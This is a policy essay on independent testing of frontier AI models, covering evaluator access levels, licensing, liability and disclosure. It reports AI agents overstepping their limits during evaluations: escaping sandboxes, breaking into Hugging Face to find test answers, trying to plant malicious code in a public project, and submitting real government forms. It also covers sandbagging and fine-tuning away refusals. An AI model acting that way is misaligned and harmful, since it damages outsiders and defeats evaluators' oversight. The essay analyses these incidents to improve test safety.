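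Access to a model's output probabilities and permission to fine-tune it both create new things to steal. An outsider can use the probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets. Fine-tuning produces a set of training examples, notes on which of them defeated the safeguards, and sometimes a new model that no longer refuses. An evaluator allowed unrestricted fine-tuning might therefore create a helpful-only model even if the developer had withheld its own.

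### Activations and gradients

Evaluators with full ("white-box") access can read and change the model's activations and use its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output. Gradients let software search systematically for inputs that cause a failure, whereas a red-teamer without them has to guess. Evaluators can also choose for themselves what fine-tuning rewards and inspect the safety classifiers separately from the model.

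Much interpretability work requires access to a model's weights. To build a "probe", for instance, researchers record the model's activations while it produces true and false statements, then train a small program to tell the two apart. They can run the probe during a dangerous-capability evaluation to look for signs that the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. A probe can be wrong, particularly on subjects unlike those it was trained on, but it can give evaluators a reason to distrust a low score that otherwise looks convincing.

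Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in its tests. But Apollo worried that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognized them as tests. More questions of the same kind would not have shown whether this was true.

White-box access carries the greatest risk of theft, because a skilled person might use activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They report that outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The evidence for its value comes from models anyone can download, so its benefits for closed models are likely but unproven.

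### Three levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of access: the model itself, information about it, and time. The information can include what the training data contained, how the safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. The amount shared can vary greatly. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, whereas full disclosure would have included the internal reports and transcripts.

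They combine the three into access levels and match each level to a phrase in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign this code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in detail.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
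| AL1 | Questions and answers, with a helpful-only version and optional classifiers | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
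| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full control over fine-tuning | Adds complete internal reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The team suggests AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Under this guidance, the hypothetical developer should offer AL3. But for a question about biological knowledge, AL2 would probably provide most of the benefit, and the developer could add white-box access if the testers suspected sandbagging.

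Charnock and colleagues proposed these levels, and the match to the Code is their own interpretation. They warn that meeting "best practice" or even "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply. The labels could also make the industry look better than it is, because even AL1 requires much more time than some evaluators have received.

### How much access evaluators have had

Apollo and UK AISI had at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who give the time as less than a week in one passage and as one week, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4, in another. That is at most a quarter of the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough time to run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but usually not to design a new test, fix it if it fails and run it again.

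Besides causing delay, a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model, so by the fourth week the evaluators may be testing a different version from the one the public will get. To address this, they could start early on a checkpoint and then repeat a short set of tests on the final version.

Government testers have sometimes had deeper access than private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, details of how the safeguards worked and a list of known weaknesses. No developer appears to have given an outside evaluator more than the 20 business days set out in the Code, or more than a broad outline of its training data.

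In 2026 some evaluators began asking to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model is too late, because a model could cause serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which outside evaluators can't see if they only have access to the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do this kind of work, but the argument holds regardless of who does it.

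*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to accepting such evaluators. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six evaluators had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

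Working inside a company mainly gives evaluators more information and time. An evaluator who can read internal documents for months may learn things that probing the model would not reveal, such as whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. But working in the building does not automatically give an evaluator permission to study a model's gradients.

### What developers ask for in return

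Developers already use several safeguards when they give outsiders access to their models. The most common is structured access, which allows approved operations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Confidentiality agreements are also routine. Under METR's arrangement at Anthropic, evaluators also work on supervised premises with company equipment, which makes it easier to control what leaves the building.

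Charnock and colleagues recommend further measures that are normal in other industries: document rooms, escorts, personnel checks, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. They present these as options and do not report how many AI developers use them. Most are cheap and well understood, so a developer that refuses deeper access on security grounds should explain why these measures would not be enough.

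Secure enclaves are further from routine use. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without revealing the developer's weights to the evaluator or the evaluator's questions to the developer. Ordinary structured access may not keep the questions private. That privacy would be especially useful in biology, where question writers worry about leaks and about developers training on the test. Enclaves currently need all parties to be online at once and are inefficient for very large computations. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could confirm a developer's results but face similar practical obstacles.

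Confidentiality terms protect real secrets, but they also limit what evaluators can tell the public. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could remove non-public information from METR's reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

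This is much better than an agreement whose effects are hidden, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. But they cannot check those conclusions, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

The arrangement therefore depends on METR's independence. The commentator SE Gyges (2026) had already questioned that independence in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its regulator,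 while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The second objection is harder to answer. METR's openness about its ties and about the redactions suggests that it takes its independence seriously, but openness gives it no power to keep its access. An evaluator that could lose access after an unwelcome finding has a reason to be cautious, even if nobody threatens it.

### Access for vetted users

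Most evaluators will never work inside a developer's office. Some can instead join a vetted-user program, which gives approved customers a version of a model with fewer restrictions. ExploitGym used two such programs.

A recent example is Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

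An approved evaluator can ask both products the same question, which helps distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge. Both are still black-box products, so the evaluator can't learn anything about the model's internals from the comparison.

Vetted access also has limits as a form of oversight. It usually begins when the product goes on sale, too late to influence the decision to release it. The company picks the users and designs the program for security or medical work, which may not suit someone trying to show that the product is unsafe. A university department with a biosecurity group might qualify, but a critic who works alone probably would not.

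Vetting is still justified for the most hazardous questions, as it is for uninvited testers' accounts. Developers could make it fairer by publishing their criteria, answering applications by a deadline and letting rejected applicants appeal. They could also state that they will never remove anyone for a critical finding.

### Open-weight models

Researchers don't need a company's permission to test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. They can read every activation, fine-tune the model and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and no company can redact their results. For these reasons, much of the white-box research that Charnock and colleagues cite used open models.

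When a model's weights are public, research on it often adds little danger to the public, since an attacker can download the same files. A researcher can still increase the danger by publishing a version with its safeguards removed, or the data used to remove them. A team that creates such a version should store it as carefully as a developer would store a helpful-only model. Export controls on the model's outputs and criminal law on illegal images apply regardless of who owns the computer.

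The main limit of open models is that the best ones are somewhat behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap may be larger for particular dangers. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

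Open models are three months behind closed ones, which makes them good for developing methods and for estimating what attackers will soon be able to do without any company's oversight. They can't replace tests of a new closed model, because it may cross a dangerous threshold that no open model has reached. Testing an open model also doesn't measure how well another company's classifiers work, and a probe that detects sandbagging in one model may fail in a model trained differently.

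### The export rule that nobody enforced

For nearly two years, US regulations contained a rule specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a wider AI export framework. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly double the amount used for the most advanced models of the time. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open ones.

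The effect on an outside evaluator would have depended on where it was based. An organization headquartered in Britain, Japan or one of 16 other favored countries and territories could have received the weights without a license if it stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. For an evaluator from India or Brazil, BIS would have presumed that it should refuse a license. The rule also exempted the permanent staff of US and allied organizations from the deemed-export restriction. The Canadian specialist in the imaginary evaluation could therefore have worked with the weights in California as a permanent employee of the outside firm, but perhaps not as a contractor.

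None of this took practical effect, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in force because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on chips and data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change removed the export classification for model weights.

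The repeal has freed few evaluators, since developers of closed models rarely gave them the weights. It has also removed a security standard that would have applied to allied organizations holding a copy of the weights. A developer that wanted to send weights to a foreign laboratory would now have to set its own security conditions by contract.

Structured access is still legally simpler because BIS has long held that using software remotely is not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, this applies on the condition that foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position without abandoning it. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the department may suddenly depart from it for a particular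 model, so a foreign evaluator cannot rely on it completely.

### Who should be allowed to evaluate

When developers choose their own evaluators, the public has to trust the developer's choice of evaluator as well as the evaluator itself. Several proposals in 2026 would give government a role but differ on how much approval an evaluator should need.

Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). A draft bill that the company circulated privately became public in October. The bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.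 An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

That reporting duty would improve on private contracts, since a developer could hardly use a confidentiality clause to stop a report that federal law required. The government's options after receiving a report would be more limited. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

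*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require evaluators to hold a license. It defines an assessment as a review by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) of a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks. Much of this is an audit of the company, and an auditor could do a good deal of it without asking a model any dangerous questions.

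Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of it. The following month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for legislation that include outside testing and embedded evaluators. Requiring embedded access by law would answer Gyges's point that a company can now withdraw it at will, but somebody would still have to decide who was fit to receive it.

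Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version of a California bill, SB 813, under which outside panels would have certified AI models and companies that volunteered to take part would have gained some legal protection. The bill stalled in 2025. By July 2026 it had passed the state Senate 31 to 7 and dealt with a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI backed four California bills, including measures on independent evaluation and auditor standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four, which the article does not name.

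A good reason to license evaluators is that incompetent ones can give false reassurance, which the public can't easily detect. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A license could also impose the rules on personal and financial ties that accountants already follow, and an evaluator that broke them or leaked a helpful-only model could lose its license. Registration alone would give much less assurance of quality, particularly if developers could choose the most lenient registered evaluator.

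Industry's main objection is that audits could expose secrets. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told ArcaMax that the "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal bill could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk. METR's assessment suggests that this risk is manageable, since its staff saw a great deal and Anthropic still controlled what they published. An auditor who reports to the government has even less need to publish what they see.

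A shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, found that the institutions meant to carry out assessments were among the least developed parts of the plan. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is implementing its AI safety law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. If Congress required licensed assessments before there were enough assessors, developers would have to wait or the agency would lower its standards. The Next Web also points out that large laboratories already do most of what OpenAI wants the law to require, while a smaller company might have to build a department to comply.

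Licensing can also shut out critics. Under one federal bill, CAISI would license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CAISI reports informally to the White House, so an administration that wanted quick releases could use licensing to favor evaluators who caused little trouble. Any licensing law should therefore require CAISI to publish its criteria and give reasons for each refusal, and should let applicants appeal to a court.

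Evaluators should need a license only where it does some good. An organization whose verdict satisfies a legal requirement should need one, because other people will rely on that verdict. Anyone who keeps a closed model's weights, or an unrestricted version of the model, outside the developer's control should need one too, because a leak could harm the public. Embedded evaluators who work on the developer's equipment could follow its security rules instead, unless their findings are used to meet a legal requirement. A university researcher with an ordinary subscription has no access that other customers lack, so she should not need a license to ask questions or publish criticism.

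## Preventing a test from harming outsiders

Even a well-qualified evaluator can run a test that harms outsiders. This was unlikely in the imaginary biology evaluation because the helpful-only model just wrote answers, and a person would have had to act on them. Evaluators who test hacking ability usually work with an AI agent, which may reach other people's computers before anyone reads its output.

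A released product's refusals and classifiers make harm to outsiders less likely, but evaluators switch some of these safeguards off to see what the model can do. The public's protection then depends on the test environment, usually a sandbox (a computer system isolated from others), and on whoever is watching it.

Cyber evaluations are also unusually hard to contain in a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. If an agent acted outside the test in one run in 10,000, the chance of it happening at least once in 10,000 runs would be about 63%.

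### Three cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products. The models left a test environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that Hugging Face's early finding was that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI later found that the models had also used accounts on four other online services.

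Hugging Face's own staff detected the intrusion and had begun containing it before its security team and OpenAI's made contact. OpenAI's account doesn't date that first contact. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates Hugging Face's public announcement to July 16 and OpenAI's to July 21.

OpenAI then shut down the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. It also brought in outside security advisers and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess the models' behavior. Its later plan included stronger network protections, regular security testing and closer monitoring.

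UK AISI's case began the same month, when it ran seven models a total of 122 times in a routine comparison of two simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on, to match what a capable attacker would have. Agents acted against real people or organizations in ten runs, nine of the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5 and one that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human reviewer rejected it.

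The institute discovered the activity on July 28, up to three days after it began, and stopped every run within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm. It told GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, before publishing its account on August 4. The two then worked together to notify the users the model had contacted.

Besides pausing its riskiest cyber tests, UK AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, as well as checks to confirm that the intended route to a solution works. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

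The third case concerns everyday work more than attacks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on others. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, notes that the detailed examples came from tasks such as web searches, data collection and form-filling. These actions may therefore not have depended on anyone switching off a safeguard.

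Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. By October 9 Anthropic had notified every affected agency and briefed the White House, and it judged the real-world impact minimal. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site, none of which the department processed. The model filed them in May and August, so the public heard about the earliest ones about five months later.

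*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The Korean summary adds that access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Cutting access removes the most direct route to outsiders but makes tests less realistic. It also does not cover staff use of the same models for ordinary work.

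### Who answers for the damage

Some headlines called OpenAI's agent "rogue". SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* quotes a critic, Klingebiel, who objected that the word shifts blame from the company to its model. The law does not allow that shift because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, existing law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. An injured outsider therefore has to find a person or an organization that did something wrong.

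Computer-crime law is a poor fit for tests that harm outsiders because it depends on what the accused intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires the access to be intentional, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorized. OpenAI's engineers intended their agents to attack software inside a sealed test, and UK AISI's staff knew that their agents could go online but did not expect them to target real people. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone who saw an agent attacking a real company and let it continue.

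That is probably right for individual employees, since the threat of prison for an honest mistake would drive careful people away from this work. But it means the criminal law gives outsiders little protection, and even less as agents become more independent, because fewer of the agents' actions result from a human decision.

A civil claim for negligence fits better. The victim would have to show that the evaluator owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. Since July 2026, an evaluator would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. Published safety practices could help a court decide what reasonable care involves.

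A victim suing for negligence still faces two obstacles. Its main loss may be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Most of the evidence also belongs to the tester. A contract claim might sometimes be possible, since GitHub confirmed to UK AISI that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer supplies a model and agrees to reduce its safeguards, while a separate evaluator builds the environment and runs the test. The two can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but an outsider can still sue either one. Legislators could make it easier for victims to recover damages by holding the tester liable regardless of fault, as US courts do for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. That would be fair to victims, who never agreed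 to the risk, but a small evaluator would need insurance or the developer's backing to afford the liability.

### What testers have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to state authorities. Arnold and Llerena explain that the three laws share one definition, which covers four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face breach fits none of the three kinds that require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

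The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet the first two conditions but is least likely to meet the third. California officials also found the breach below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

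Under these conditions, a developer must understand an incident before deciding whether to report it. Investigators often need weeks to establish whether a model was deceiving anyone. Arnold and Llerena prefer laws that cover unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

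The laws also apply only to developers, so a separate organization that runs a test has no duty to report. A report to a state office does not ensure that anyone tells the victim. A more useful rule for outsiders would require whoever ran the test to warn affected people promptly, whatever the size of the damage.

Europe's rules went further in this case. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report but may not cover similar incidents in future. GovAI adds that the EU system does not require an independent investigation afterward.

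The US federal government responded to Anthropic's October disclosure. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST, the NSA and CISA also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

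Neely (2026) defends voluntary disclosure in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, which describes an October test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs in which AI agents targeted Epoch AI's live website without harming anyone. Both organizations published accounts, although no regulator required them to. Neely thinks the certainty that the other side would publish did more to improve standards than any pending bill. But Epoch AI studies AI and was well placed to recognize and describe what had happened, whereas a small business might notice only that its website had failed.

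### The missing rules on evidence

The quality of a report depends on the records behind it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor who arrives months later can examine only the records that survive.

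Old records matter because a developer may discover an incident months after it happened. On July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that the scan missed. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted the January records, the affected organization might never have received a warning.

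Keeping evidence also carries risks. Transcripts of successful attacks are hazardous material. A company may also fear that its own investigation will help someone sue it, since the analysis that helps engineers repair a system also helps a plaintiff prove that the system was defective. Michael Celone and colleagues argue that this fear leads AI firms to produce too little formal analysis of what went wrong, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026).

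A sensible law would require testers to keep the original transcripts, network records and settings in restricted storage for a fixed period, so that a company can't escape liability by deleting them. It could give some legal protection to the later analysis, so that a company that investigates honestly is not worse off than one that avoids finding out what happened.

### Prior approval or ordinary security

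Some people who want to prevent another incident think such tests should need approval beforehand, as work with listed pathogens does. Approval would address a conflict of interest, since the team that wants the result now also decides how much risk outsiders should bear. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues more generally that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

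UK AISI's account supports this view. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An outside reviewer might have asked whether the old judgment still held. UK AISI was not careless by the standards of its field. It describes its settings as common practice, and Joshua Saxe, a former AI security specialist at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal". If normal practice was unsafe, leaving each tester to follow it would not have protected outsiders.

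These were also ordinary security failures. Saxe thought OpenAI should have cut its test environment off from the outside world, though he did not know the details of its setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor its evaluation as it ran. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, and its four incidents happened because an outside partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

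On this view, a license would add delay without fixing the fault, because an official could approve a good plan that somebody then set up badly. It also would not cover the many risky tasks outside formal tests. A rule for tests with safeguards off would probably have missed much of what Anthropic disclosed in October.

Anthropic blames the incidents on two faults in its models as well as on security. The models tend to explain away evidence that a supposed simulation is real, and they are willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better training might make both faults rarer. But UK AISI says it was not previously clear that models with such training needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone, so evaluators should not count on good behavior when designing a test.

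The ordinary-security view would gain support if evaluators adopted isolation and live monitoring, kept testing stronger models thousands of times, and stopped harming outsiders. Anthropic has started to try something like this. It paused outside cyber evaluations, asked the partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and then let them resume. When it checked recent internal evaluations, it found faulty settings but no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox to reach something forbidden.

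The case for prior approval would be stronger if incidents continued among testers who had adopted those practices, or if testers kept skipping them under pressure. The Trajectory Labs test modestly supports the second possibility, because it took place after Anthropic had published its practices and, by the firm's own account, there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Researchers could also give experienced reviewers the original plans for several past tests without revealing which ones went wrong. If the reviewers could not identify the dangerous plans, requiring approval would add paperwork but prevent little harm.

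For now, the evidence favors requiring test teams to follow known security practices and having someone outside the team confirm that they do before the test starts. This is a form of prior approval, but it does not have to involve a government license for each test. A developer could get standing approval for a design it uses repeatedly, and seek a new review whenever the model becomes much more capable or the network access changes. Government approval is easier to justify for tests that must use the live internet, because no sandbox separates the agent from the public.

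### What a reviewer should see first

A reviewer should have the authority to refuse the test and should see evidence, not just assurances, on each of these points. Several come from the practices that Anthropic now asks of its partners:

- **The need for the setting.** The team should name each safeguard it will switch off and explain what it could not learn otherwise. A monitor that only watches for actions outside the test can usually stay on, because it does not stop the model from showing its ability inside.
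- **Isolation, checked on the day.** The default should be no internet access. If the test needs some, the team should list the permitted destinations and show that it can detect and stop anything else.
- **A trial of the sandbox.** Under close supervision and without internet access, the team should already have tried to find weaknesses in the environment with the same model that it plans to test.
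- **A task that works.** Someone should have confirmed that the agent can complete the task by the intended route, since an impossible task encourages it to look elsewhere. No fictional target should share its name with a real organization.
- **Clear limits in the instructions.** The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. It should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that no connection exists.
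- **A person who can stop the run.** The plan should name that person and a deputy, and live monitoring should alert them automatically.
- **Consent from outsiders.** If the test will knowingly touch another organization's systems, that organization should have agreed in advance. Epoch AI has proposed informed consent as a minimum standard for the industry.
- **A plan for telling victims.** It should include a deadline, contact details for the platforms involved and the name of whoever will make the call, and it should not wait for the full investigation.
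- **Records and money.** The team should say what evidence it will keep, where and for how long. The contract should state whether the developer or the evaluator will compensate an injured outsider, and that party should be able to pay.
- **Earlier failures.** The reviewer should see any previous incident or near miss with the same model or environment, including ones that the law did not require anyone to report.

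## Reporting results without spreading the hazard

Suppose the imaginary biology evaluation has harmed nobody and produced two findings. The helpful-only model answered several sensitive questions correctly, and a red-teamer got similar answers from the version the company plans to sell. The company's engineers need the details of both. Other developers, governments and the public have reasons to want them too, but every extra reader could leak or misuse them.

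The team has roughly five choices:

| Choice | Who can check the claim | Who can fix the problem | Who might misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone with the skills and equipment | Everyone responsible for an affected system, including those the team has never heard of | Anyone who understands it |
| Publish a summary | Readers can judge the method but not the evidence | Only people who get the details separately | Attackers, who learn where to look |
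| Share with vetted readers | The approved readers | Approved readers who run an affected system | A dishonest or careless reader |
| Tell only the developer or a government | The recipient, who may have a stake in the answer | The developer; a government can usually only press it to act | An insider, or an agency that would rather use the flaw than see it fixed |
| Withhold from everyone else | Only the team | Only the team, if it can | A thief, or someone who finds the same thing independently |

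A team cannot recall results once it publishes them, so it has good reason to share them with a small group first and widen the group later. But if the group never widens, other affected companies stay exposed and nobody catches the team's mistakes, which is also the main drawback of classified results.

A fault in a model's safeguards loses most of its value to attackers once the developer repairs it, so the evaluation team may be able to publish the details later. A correct answer about a pathogen stays dangerous because the developer can't change the underlying biology. The team can report that the model gave such an answer without ever printing it.

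### The Science paper on AI-designed proteins

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and several colleagues began testing whether this software would catch harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The software often missed them. *Science* published their paper on October 2, 2025.

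The team spent ten months working confidentially with screening companies and others on tests and fixes. It said nothing publicly until the fixes were in wide use, following the custom in cybersecurity.

Deciding what to publish was harder. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council saw an early version and told the team they probably shouldn't distribute it. *Science* then rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Both reactions were reasonable. Scientists need enough detail to repeat an experiment, but the team was trying to keep attackers from repeating this one.

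The published paper describes the problem and reports that the fixes caught most of the sequences the software had missed. The team withheld the more sensitive data and code, including the AI-generated sequences for potential toxins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the withheld material.

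Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how IBBIS handles requests. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement with nondisclosure terms before they receive anything. The material is divided into several tiers by potential hazard. The rules allow for declassification if the risk subsides, and for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program running.

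This largely meets the journal's objection, since an approved scientist can repeat the analysis. But IBBIS has some ties to the research. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS employee among the contributors, and the team funded the program. Nothing suggests that either fact has influenced a decision. Still, a scientist who suspected an error in the paper would have to ask IBBIS for the data, and the nondisclosure terms might limit what a rebuttal could include. Microsoft's description mentions no deadline for decisions and no way to appeal them.

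Even full access would leave the size of the danger uncertain. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic.

While the work was secret, the team reasoned that it could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close enough to the problem. This rule is useful because telling them adds little to what they could do anyway. It is less safe with someone who has the skills but has never had the idea, so a committee still needs to ask about an applicant's purpose.

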